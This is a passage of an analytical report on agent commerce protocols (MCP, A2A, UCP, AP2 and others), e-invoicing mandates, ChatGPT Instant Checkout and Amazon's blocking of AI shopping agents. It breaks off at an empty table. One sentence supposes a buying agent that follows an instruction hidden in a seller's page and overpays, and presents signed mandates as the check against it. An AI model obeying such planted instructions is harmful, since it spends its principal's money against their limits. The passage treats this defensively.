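| France | Since 1 September 2026, all businesses in scope must be able to receive structured invoices, and large and intermediate-sized ones must send them. Smaller firms have until 1 September 2027 to start sending, according to Salvador (2026), in *France moves business invoicing beyond the emailed PDF* |
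| European Union | From 1 July 2030, structured invoices and digital reporting for sales between businesses in different member states. Countries that already require real-time reporting of domestic sales must align their systems by 2035, under the European Commission's *Adoption of the VAT in the Digital Age package* (2025) |

The EU rules also make more national laws likely. Since April 2025, member states have been able to require electronic invoices for domestic trade without asking the EU first, according to *ViDA and VAT modernisation*, a guide from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Governments want the data because it helps them collect VAT, and they don't care much whether a small firm saves money on clerks. The calculation that kept small firms away from EDI therefore no longer decides whether they use electronic invoices.

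By August 2026, 89% of Belgian businesses had registered with Peppol, according to *89 Prozent der belgischen Unternehmen bei Peppol registriert* by the Belgian broadcaster BRF. It adds that the start was slow because firms struggled to connect their old software. After half a century of EDI, 6% of EU businesses sell through it. The two figures measure different things, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap.

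France's start has been rougher. LeMagIT's *Facture électronique* (2026) reports a software executive's estimate of about 50 million invoices by late November, against a target of more than 3 billion. Most firms do not have to send any yet, so the figure should rise. *Facturation électronique* (Legouge, 2026) found that platforms were still rejecting some invoices after two months, partly because of wrong addresses, though the rate was falling. The network has seven million identifiers, and a wrong address still stops an invoice, as it did in the 1970s.

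Finland suggests that electronic invoicing can spread without strict compulsion. Finnish law gives a business the right to demand a structured invoice from its supplier, which is milder than Belgium's rule. Finland's national network carries 325 million transactions a year, compared with 780,000 over Peppol, according to OpenPeppol's *E-Invoicing without borders*. But Peppol traffic between Finland and Belgium "skyrocketed" after the Belgian law, according to two staff members at Finland's Peppol authority in OpenPeppol's *More efficient global trade* (2026). Finnish firms already had the technology, and the change came from the Belgian side.

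### Which of the missing pieces mattered

The three markets have different combinations of the things that open automated commerce lacked:

| | Shares | Advertising space | Peppol invoices | Brake pads from a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform goods | Yes | Same sizes, but sites and readers differ | Uniform documents for any goods | Only within one part number |
| Who decides who may take part | Exchanges and regulators | Exchanges and buying platforms | OpenPeppol and national authorities | Nobody |
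| Who covers an unpaid bill | The clearing house | Usually nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What pushed firms to join | Large investors and exchanges | Google and other large buyers | Governments | Nothing so far |
| What limits a loss | Automatic checks before each order | Tiny prices and campaign budgets | The invoice itself moves no money | Whatever the wholesaler sets |

All three markets have admission rules and a powerful party that wanted firms to join. Only the share market guarantees settlement. Advertisers do without it, probably because showing an ad once costs a fraction of a cent and a platform can stop dealing with a bad seller. A $6,200 order of pads is too large for that approach, so the wholesaler would need either guaranteed settlement or some other remedy.

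Better message formats explain little about why these markets could automate. FIX and OpenRTB are ordinary lists of fields, and both need private guides and tests, as EDI does. These markets also automated without general reasoning software, whose absence Petrova and colleagues blamed for the failure of earlier agents. Their explanation could still be right, because uniform goods remove most of the need for reasoning, while buying brake pads from an unfamiliar catalogue may require it.

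Peppol is also weaker evidence than it appears from its numbers, because it automates invoicing for deals that people have usually already made. This makes it closer to EDI than to open automated commerce. It does show that a law can quickly bring small firms onto a common network, which EDI never did.

These three markets were chosen because they succeeded, so they can suggest causes but cannot prove them. Each has several advantages, and nobody can remove one to see what happens. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since valuable markets attract both regulators and automation. Clearing houses, at least, came before automation, because they are older than computers, and FIX was added to a market where strangers already had a way to trust each other.

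A better test would be a failed market that had some of the same advantages, such as Covisint. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler set it up in 2000 as an online exchange for buying car parts. It had admission rules and large, powerful buyers, but its owners had sold it by 2004. Its goods were not uniform, because much of what suppliers made was designed for one customer. Suppliers also had no reason to want the exchange, and many feared that its auctions would only push their prices down.

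## The agent protocols of 2024 to 2026

Covisint asked car makers and their suppliers to join one exchange. The latest attempts start from the open web, and the buyer is an LLM agent that can read whatever it finds there. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the car-parts wholesaler gives such an agent the familiar task of getting 500 sets of brake pads within ten days for at most 12.40 dollars a set. The agent searches the web, reads several manufacturers' pages and compares their terms.

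If a manufacturer offers no interface for machines, an agent can try to use the manufacturer's website as a person would. Anthropic's Computer Use (October 2024) and OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) work this way, sending clicks and keystrokes to ordinary pages, according to Petrova and colleagues. Like Jango, they need no cooperation from the shop, and a shop may block them for the same reasons. Since November 2024, companies have also published a series of protocols, each covering part of a purchase, for sellers who want agents as customers.

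### MCP: tools that the model reads about

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way to connect language models to outside software. Linking ten AI applications to 1,000 services could otherwise require 10,000 custom connections, whereas with MCP each of the 1,010 programs has to support the protocol once.

A seller runs an MCP server, which offers functions called tools. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. A pad manufacturer could offer a tool named `quote_pads` with the description "Returns a price for brake pads. One set is four pads, for one axle. Prices exclude freight." The wholesaler's model reads this, decides that the tool suits its task and sends a call:

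```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: padmaker.example
Mcp-Name: quote_pads
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"quote_pads",
  "arguments":{"part":"BPX-118","sets":500,
               "deliver_by":"2026-12-11"},
  "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
           {"name":"wholesaler-agent","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

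The first five lines are an ordinary web request, and the rest is JSON. The server might return a price of $11.90 a set and a delivery date. The caller chooses the name under `clientInfo`, so it does not prove that the wholesaler sent the request.

FIPA's call for proposals named an ontology and was formally defined in terms of agents' beliefs. MCP replaces the ontology with two sentences of English and does not use beliefs at all. This makes a tool much easier to describe, but Petrova and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that the model interpreted a description as its author intended.

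The protocol has also come to work more like the web. Early versions opened a session between the two programs and kept a two-way connection. The version of 28 July 2026 dropped the session, so any of a company's servers can answer any request. Developers had asked for this because it makes MCP servers more reliable and easier to expand, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). FIPA's long conversations had fitted the web badly for similar reasons, so the change supports the view that this mismatch mattered.

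Using ordinary language does not remove the old danger that a seller's program might treat a price enquiry as an order. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. None broke the formal rules for schemas, but 58.8% had no hints. The MCP specification also requires client programs to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. An agent that visits an unfamiliar manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a hint that `quote_pads` will not place an order.

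Developers have adopted MCP widely. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, although that count includes automatic installations. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,302 projects that appeared to be MCP servers, though some probably are not. These figures cover every use of MCP, from reading files to searching databases, and it is unknown how many of the tools sell anything.

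### A2A: a seller that is also an agent

MCP treats the seller as a set of functions. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, the seller has its own agent, which can ask questions, refuse or take time to respond.

The manufacturer publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The card sits at a fixed path on the manufacturer's own website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The wholesaler's agent fetches it and sends its request with the method `SendMessage`. The manufacturer's agent then opens a task, which has an identifier and moves through named states. For the brake pads the states could run as follows:

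| Task state | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The manufacturer's agent has accepted the request for processing |
| Working | It is checking stock and delivery dates |
| Input required | It asks whether the pads need wear sensors |
| Working | The wholesaler's agent has answered, and the work continues |
| Completed | It returns an offer of 500 sets at 11.90 dollars |

A task can also fail, and either side can end it early. The wholesaler's agent can look up the state with `GetTask` at any time, so the wholesaler no longer needs the server it needed with FIPA, one that outsiders could reach. But A2A has no equivalent of FIPA's `propose` or `accept-proposal`. "Completed" could mean that the manufacturer has made an offer or that it has sold 500 sets, so the agents have to specify which in their messages.

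The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open standards for agents. The signature lets the wholesaler's agent detect an altered card. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted MCP since December 2025, and A2A joined it on 27 August 2026, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced.

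A2A's adoption is harder to judge than MCP's. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and some use it in production, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). But *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both can be true, since a company can lend its name to a standard without using it.

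### ACP and UCP: a checkout for agents

An offer from either protocol still has to become an order. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, for purchases inside ChatGPT, a service OpenAI later scaled back. A purchase has four steps:

1. The agent asks the shop's server to open a checkout session and sends the items, the quantity and the delivery address.
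2. The server returns the prices, the tax, the delivery options and the total. The agent can change its choices, and the server recalculates.
3. The buyer's payment provider issues a token that is valid for this shop and this session only, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.
4. The agent sends the token to the shop, which charges it through its own payment provider and returns an order number.

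With a limit of 6,200 dollars on the token, the manufacturer could charge 5,950 dollars for the pads and add 180 for freight, but could not add 300. The agent never handles the card number, and a thief who copied the token could not spend it elsewhere. The shop remains the seller and can refuse the order.

Google and Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops, launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. It also has a checkout, and it adds a way to discover what a shop supports. A shop publishes a profile at `/.well-known/ucp` on its website, and the agent has one too. In an example from Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, both sides support checkout and delivery, but only the shop supports discounts, so the purchase goes ahead without them. ebXML compared two profiles similarly, but its designers left the comparison unfinished for years.

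Checkout under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) resembles EDI in its details. The April specification (2026) gives amounts in cents, so a total of 6,200 dollars appears as 620000, as it would on an X12 invoice. UCP uses language models to choose among products, but not to interpret prices.

Industries also still have to agree on vocabularies. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* record separate councils for food, hotels and payments. The hotel council, whose members include Hilton, Marriott and Booking.com, took until 25 September 2026 to produce a first draft for booking a room, with rules for guest details and payment in stages. No council for car parts has been announced, so the number of brake pads in a set would still depend on the manufacturer's description.

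UCP's latest release is dated 25 August 2026. Google and Shopify hold permanent seats on its governing council, which Stripe joined in April, and its technical council includes people from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Yet Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) put adoption at just 26 sites in September. American merchants can use Google's UCP checkout features only after Google selects them, and merchants in Canada and Australia must wait until 2027, according to Rijo's *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (2026). Although the specification is open, a manufacturer could publish a perfect profile and still not appear where Google's users shop.

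### Mandates, recognised agents and payment

A payment token does not show what the wholesaler wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates to record this. In its original design, the principal signs an intent mandate that sets the limits of a purchase, and both the principal and the seller sign a cart mandate for one particular basket. UCP has an extension that carries AP2 mandates during checkout.

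The wholesaler's intent mandate could allow 500 sets at up to 12.40 dollars, for delivery by 11 December. If the agent misreads a page, or follows an instruction hidden in it, and agrees to 12.60 dollars, the seller's software can detect that the basket exceeds the price limit, so no one has to trust the agent's judgement. But a fault like Knight Capital's could send the same valid order many times, so the software that checks a mandate must also record that the agent has used it.

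A mandate also leaves some choices open. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a customer who lets an agent book a holiday for under 3,000 dollars. The customer has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms the agent accepted and stops riskier purchases until a person approves them. For the brake pads, one recorded term could be that the manufacturer takes no returns.

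Card companies address a different question, whether a shop should let the agent in at all. eBay could only block addresses and could not tell a customer's program from a competitor's. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025 with the internet company Cloudflare, an approved agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. Visa can also limit how much the agent spends or the kinds of shop where it may pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from April 2025, similarly ties payment tokens to registered agents.

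Telescript's network also verified the name on each agent, but a shop had to join General Magic's system first. Visa and Mastercard begin with millions of shops that already take their cards. Contracts link the buyer to a bank, the bank to the card network, and the network to the shop through another bank. Online advertising has a similar chain of contracts, but with cards a bank can also reverse a disputed payment. Petrova and colleagues consider payment the layer missing from both the agent systems of the 1990s and the Semantic Web, and expect a protocol to fail if it has no plan for payment.

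That is probably right for shops, but less so for the wholesaler. Trade customers usually pay by bank transfer thirty days after the invoice, which gives them time to inspect the goods. A 2.5% card fee would cost the manufacturer 155 dollars on a 6,200-dollar order.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in 2025, needs no card or account. It uses the status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers had reserved but hardly anyone had used. When an agent requests data from a server, the server replies with that code, a price and an address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The server checks the payment and sends the data.

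Paying for the brake pads in advance is too risky, especially because no bank can reverse the payment. But the wholesaler's agent could sensibly pay a cent for a current stock list. Greenwald and Kephart suggested in 1999 that shops charge shopbots for prices, and x402 finally makes such small charges practical.

Set against the eight needs of the brake-pad order, the protocols divide the work like this:

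| Protocol | Started by | Needs it meets |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | Connection, message format, and meanings in ordinary language |
| A2A | Google | Connection, format, order of messages, and discovery once the agent knows the seller's website |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Format, fixed meanings for the checkout, order of messages, payment |
| UCP | Google and Shopify | The same as ACP, and discovery once the agent knows the seller's website |
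| AP2 | Google | Proof of authority, and evidence for a dispute |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | Visa, Mastercard | Identity, payment, and a remedy through the card networks' rules |
| x402 | Coinbase | Payment |

The protocols are weakest at helping an agent find a seller, because A2A and UCP both start from a website whose address the agent already has.

### Will the MCP Registry fail like UDDI?

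The official MCP Registry, a central list of public servers, opened in September 2025 and was still a preview according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Petrova and colleagues expect it to fail, arguing that every generation has built a central way to find agents or services, from FIPA's directories to UDDI, and that none has worked at the scale of the open web. They propose decentralised discovery instead, in which agents carry identifiers that no single registry controls.

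The registry does have some of UDDI's symptoms. It grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, as Afsar measured. Afsar then drew 400 at random from a group that users install on their own computers, and tried to start each one once, without passwords or repairs:

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a first connection | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or connect | 150 | 37.5% |
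| Needed a password or key | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Some of them might have worked on a second attempt. The sample also comes from less than a third of the registry, and a pad manufacturer would more likely run a server on the internet. Internet servers may be no more reliable, though. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed internet servers disappeared within three days.

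But Petrova and colleagues' rule is too broad. Google's search index and the Apple and Google app stores are all centralised, and they work at enormous scale. A search engine collects pages that shops already maintain for their customers, ranks them and drops the dead ones. An app store controls how people install software on their phones, so developers keep their entries current. UDDI asked firms to type in entries that nobody checked and few buyers read. The lack of buyers and checks explains its failure better than centralisation does.

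App stores are a weak counterexample in one respect, because they are closed markets whose operators decide who gets in. Search engines do not have this problem. Petrova and colleagues also list schema.org among the central mechanisms that failed, but it is a vocabulary for shops' own pages, not a registry, and they report that it was on more than 31% of web pages in 2016. Their preferred alternative, the Agent Network Protocol, has no large deployment yet.

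The MCP Registry has better defences than UDDI had. Publishers have to show that they control the web domain or account in their server's name, much as ads.txt ties a seller to a site. Maintainers can also remove spam, malicious code and impostors that users report (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry leaves ranking servers and testing whether they work to other directories.

Those directories may matter more than the registry. *Ads for Agents* (2026) lists separate catalogues from Docker, GitHub and Microsoft, and one for Anthropic's Claude. *From Language to Action* (2026) finds that the bottleneck for agents is often locating the right tool among many uneven descriptions, so a company that makes agents has good reason to select a smaller set of tools for them, as an app store does with apps. Advertisers already see value in a place on such lists. *Ads for Agents* counted 173 advertising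 networks for agents, so the directories could become like price-comparison sites, where shops pay to appear.

The wholesaler's agent may not need a registry, because it can find a manufacturer's website with an ordinary search engine and then fetch the agent card or UCP profile from its fixed address. The web has combined central search with decentralised files since the 1990s. This method fails when a manufacturer shows its catalogue and prices only to approved trade customers, which is common in car parts. A high search ranking is also no evidence that a firm delivers on time.

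### Are the protocols converging?

Some of the rival protocols have merged or now share governance. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol (also abbreviated ACP) into A2A in August 2025. MCP and A2A now share a foundation, whose membership grew from 247 organisations in mid-August 2026 to 305 on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). UCP can run over MCP or A2A instead of competing with them, and Stripe helps to govern UCP even though it wrote the other ACP with OpenAI. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on further agent protocols.

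New standards still keep appearing. In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced one for how personal agents deal with businesses. Their partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Shopify and Stripe also help to write UCP. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner because there probably won't be one. By the end of that month someone had mapped who was standardising what, according to Lane's *Someone Mapped Who Is Standardizing Agentic Commerce* (2026).

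Membership in a standards council is weak evidence of convergence, because it requires little of a large company. Microsoft and IBM sat on ebXML's committees while they promoted web services. The products companies build are better evidence. MCP is close to being the common way to connect a model to tools, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support it in their cloud services. Checkout and payment remain divided among competing protocols, partly because the company whose protocol wins there would help decide who reaches the customer and who collects a fee.

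The protocols also change quickly. UCP had four releases between January and August 2026. A2A has renamed its methods and moved its agent card since 2025. The July version of MCP was incompatible with earlier ones, although its maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature. Shopify can handle such changes for all its shops at once. A pad manufacturer that runs its own order system would have to pay a programmer each time, as EDI suppliers do when a hub issues a new guide.

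## ChatGPT Instant Checkout and the retailers' response

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) had a large-scale trial from its first day because OpenAI built it into ChatGPT as a feature called Instant Checkout. OpenAI launched the feature on 29 September 2025 and began to withdraw it just over five months later.

### From launch to withdrawal

ChatGPT could already suggest products, but users had to follow a link to buy them on the shop's website. Instant Checkout added a "Buy" button to the chat. The user tapped it and confirmed the order, address and card, and ChatGPT passed the details to the shop. The shop paid OpenAI a small fee on each purchase (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly from ChatGPT*).

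More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), Americans could immediately buy from Etsy's American sellers, and "over a million Shopify merchants" would follow soon. At first, each order could contain only one item. OpenAI said merchants who already used Stripe could accept these payments by adding as little as one line of code.

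Users had to confirm each step before ChatGPT acted, so Instant Checkout was a shopping assistant rather than open automated commerce. Still, it tested whether shops and their customers would accept purchases made outside the shop.

In early March 2026, Gehan and Muppidi broke the news in *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT*. According to Futurism, an OpenAI spokesperson told them that checkout was "transitioning to apps". Retailers and other companies build these apps, which run inside ChatGPT. On 24 March, OpenAI confirmed the change in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. OpenAI kept ACP, but its new role was to carry product lists and promotions from shops to ChatGPT.

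### About a dozen Shopify merchants

On 3 March, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That figure covered Google's tools as well as ChatGPT, so the number selling through Instant Checkout may have been lower. A dozen merchants is about one in 80,000 of the million that OpenAI had announced.

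The number lost its context as others repeated it. The Keyword, a news site, first reports that around 12 of Shopify's merchants had gone live with Instant Checkout, but later on the same page it gives the total as around 12 merchants, which leaves out Walmart and all the Etsy sellers.

### Why so few people bought

A shortage of shops and a shortage of buyers can cause each other, a problem UDDI also had. With so few Shopify merchants taking part, most users who asked about a product would not have seen a "Buy" button, and a merchant who saw few sales had little reason to do the work of joining.

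Walmart had joined Instant Checkout, so its results help separate the two causes. According to the research firm Forrester, Walmart told *Wired* that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was "three times lower" for products sold inside the chat than for those that required a click to its website. In other words, shoppers bought about a third as often in the chat. A shortage of merchants cannot explain that gap. But the products in the two groups may have differed, and Walmart would rather have shoppers on its own site.

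Forrester's consumer data show that Americans made little use of Instant Checkout from its launch to its end. Retail Systems' *OpenAI expands e-commerce search tool following Instant Checkout suspension* reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but completed few purchases, and that few individual sellers signed up.

The Keyword attributes this partly to habit, since shoppers preferred familiar websites that already had their card details and past orders. The limit of one item per order probably discouraged them too, because someone who wanted a lamp and two bulbs would have had to place separate orders and perhaps pay for delivery more than once. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists multi-item baskets, loyalty schemes, signing up merchants and keeping product data accurate among the reported difficulties.

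Accurate data matter because a shop's stock changes all day. If an Etsy seller has one vintage lamp and sells it directly on Etsy, ChatGPT may keep recommending it until it receives new data. The shop can decline the order, but the customer has wasted the effort. The Keyword reports that keeping millions of catalogues current was hard. It also blames OpenAI for not building a system to collect sales tax in each American state. This criticism is less convincing because under ACP the shop's own server calculates the tax.

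Later developments make the data problem look smaller. Shopify now sends its merchants' product data to ChatGPT from one central catalogue, so individual shops don't have to do any work. By 24 March seven large retailers, including Target, Sephora and Best Buy, were also using ACP to help ChatGPT's users find their products. These retailers were willing to share their catalogues but not, at least at that point, to let shoppers check out in ChatGPT.

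A product list is less work than a checkout, which may be part of the reason, but several companies also made clear that they wanted to control the sale. Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's UCP gave merchants more control over the shopping experience than ACP did. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT so that it could link customers' accounts and loyalty points. A Shopify vice-president praised the new arrangement because customers pay in the merchant's own online store, with its brand "front and center".

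The music shops that blocked BargainFinder had the same concern. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it tried to address this concern by leaving payment, returns and customer support to merchants. But a sale inside the chat still gave merchants no chance to suggest a second product.

OpenAI's explanation is that the first version lacked the flexibility the company wanted to offer. This is consistent with all the other explanations, so it does not help much in choosing between them. The best-supported explanation is probably that many shoppers saw no advantage in paying inside the chat and that large retailers did not want them to.

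Instant Checkout was one consumer product that lasted less than six months, so it is weak evidence about trade between firms. Most of what reportedly put shoppers off would not matter to the car-parts wholesaler, which has no loyalty card, does not browse, and orders a single part number. The wholesaler would care more than shoppers do about accurate stock data, because it could miss its deadline if a manufacturer turned out to have 300 sets instead of 500. The case does suggest that the software's reading ability was not the main obstacle, since people were already using ChatGPT to choose products.

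### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to handling purchases on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The agent now pays on the shop's ordinary website with a payment token. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user confirms each purchase with a Face ID check. At first, only American Pro subscribers can use the wallet.

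Shops do not have to sign up for ChatGPT Wallet, which removes one of the main difficulties of Instant Checkout. But some shops block agents on purpose, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks shops to make sure they are not doing so by accident and that their fraud checks recognise legitimate purchases by agents.

### Which agents the retailers let in

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes four different policies as of October:

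| Retailer | Policy on other companies' agents |
|---|---|
| QVC, a television shopping company | Agents may complete purchases |
| Walmart | Shoppers can pick a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, but Sparky then takes over the basket |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Amazon | Blocks them and builds its own |

Amazon's policy matters most because of the company's size. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had begun to block the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live web pages. It had already blocked the one that collects training text. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told the magazine that Amazon wanted to be "the front door" and not just the back end of the internet. In May 2026 Amazon built its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, according to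 Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

Amazon also has a service, "Buy For Me", that completes purchases on other merchants' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon began testing it in April 2025, and Forrester notes that some merchants objected. Amazon forbids other companies to do roughly the same thing on its own site, although since March 2026 merchants have been able to submit their products to "Buy For Me" themselves.

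In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed Amazon's personalised recommendations. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

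The first two complaints have technical remedies, such as the signed requests in Visa's protocol. The complaint about recommendations has none, because an agent that buys what its owner asked for has little reason to consider the other products Amazon would like to show.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already sued the AI search company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

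Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the release that it would not allow this. Comet did not send Amazon a label identifying it as an agent, which Amazon could have used to block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, after indicating that it was a close call. The appeals court paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August three judges set it aside. The opinion, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), turns on a single word. The federal law punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges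 asked who had accessed Amazon's:

1. The law applies to persons, and the assistant is a tool, so the assistant itself cannot be the one who accesses anything.
2. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it.
3. The user's browser did communicate with Amazon's servers. The user therefore accessed them, with the assistant's help.

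The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could make its own customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges reasoned that customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon.

Bidder's Edge had queried eBay from its own computers, and eBay stopped it under the law of trespass. Perplexity's Comet works more like the first version of Jango, which ran in the customer's browser, and this design decided the legal question in Perplexity's case. An agent that visits a shop from its maker's servers might fare worse. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself would count as gaining access.

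The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents either. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

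On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The notice to Muse's users also relies on a contract, the conditions that customers accept when they shop on Amazon. Contract law may prove a stronger basis for excluding agents than a law against hacking, but Amazon will not be eager to sue the customers who accepted those conditions.

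### How many purchases agents complete

Counts of completed purchases are scarce and come from companies that promote the services. In December 2025 Visa announced that agents had completed "hundreds" of transactions in its pilots. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander announced the first live payment in Europe that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, in a controlled environment.

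The Chinese figures are far larger. Alipay, the payment service linked to the online retailer Alibaba, reported in February 2026 that its AI payment service had reached 120 million transactions. Most were orders for food and drink that people placed through Qwen, Alibaba's AI app, with Alibaba's delivery marketplace. Qwen reportedly had 300 million monthly users, so there were about two purchases for every five users. The total does not separate orders that a user approved on the spot from those that an agent placed later under preset conditions. The app, the payment service and the marketplace also belong to one group of companies, so this is a closed system like those in which machines already traded.

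U.S. figures on shopping that begins with AI are much higher, but they measure something else. A survey by PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, found that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI. Of the most recent purchases that AI had helped with, 59.7% ended on Amazon's website. Since Amazon blocks other companies' agents, most of those buyers probably placed the order themselves or used Amazon's own tools.

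Forrester expects payments by agents to take off first between firms, where payments are highly repeatable. Its example is an agent that pays a small fee each time it uses a web service. EDI has also worked for decades for repeated payments between firms that know each other. An order for 500 sets of brake pads from a new supplier is not that kind of payment, and none of these figures covers it.

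## What language models change about shared meaning

Instant Checkout had problems with catalogues, habits and retailers, but few with language. EDI, FIPA, ebXML and the Semantic Web all needed firms to agree beforehand on what their words and codes meant. Petrova and colleagues argue that the work of establishing meaning has moved twice, from the agent platform in FIPA to the data in the Semantic Web, and then to the model in LLM agents.

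For the brake pads, an LLM agent needs only a page with the plain text "set of 4, front axle", not a shared ontology or markup.

Petrova and colleagues add that each generation's failures depended on where it placed the work of establishing shared meaning. Few firms joined the platforms or wrote the markup. A language model fails differently because it nearly always produces some interpretation, and wrong interpretations look much like right ones.

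*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that a language model can compare two data formats, work out which fields correspond and write the code that converts one into the other. Maintaining connections, handling new versions and encoding business rules would then take a single prompt or a few examples. If that is right, the car-parts trade does not need to agree on a vocabulary.

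### Ordinary pages against structured interfaces

One way to test the claim is to give agents the same shopping tasks with and without a shared vocabulary. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops with 4,421 real product offers, mostly computer parts and other electronics. Agents based on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or the cheapest white Xbox with enough storage. They reached the shops in four ways:

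- **Ordinary pages:** the agent clicked links and filled in forms.
- **Search index:** a search engine had already copied the text of all the pages, and the agent searched that.
- **MCP:** each shop offered its own functions, with its own names for the fields in its answers.
- **NLWeb:** each shop answered questions in ordinary language and returned its results in the schema.org vocabulary.

The F1 score in the table is 1 if the agent returns exactly the right offers, and falls with each wrong or missing one. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and its provider charges for them.

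| Route | Average score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
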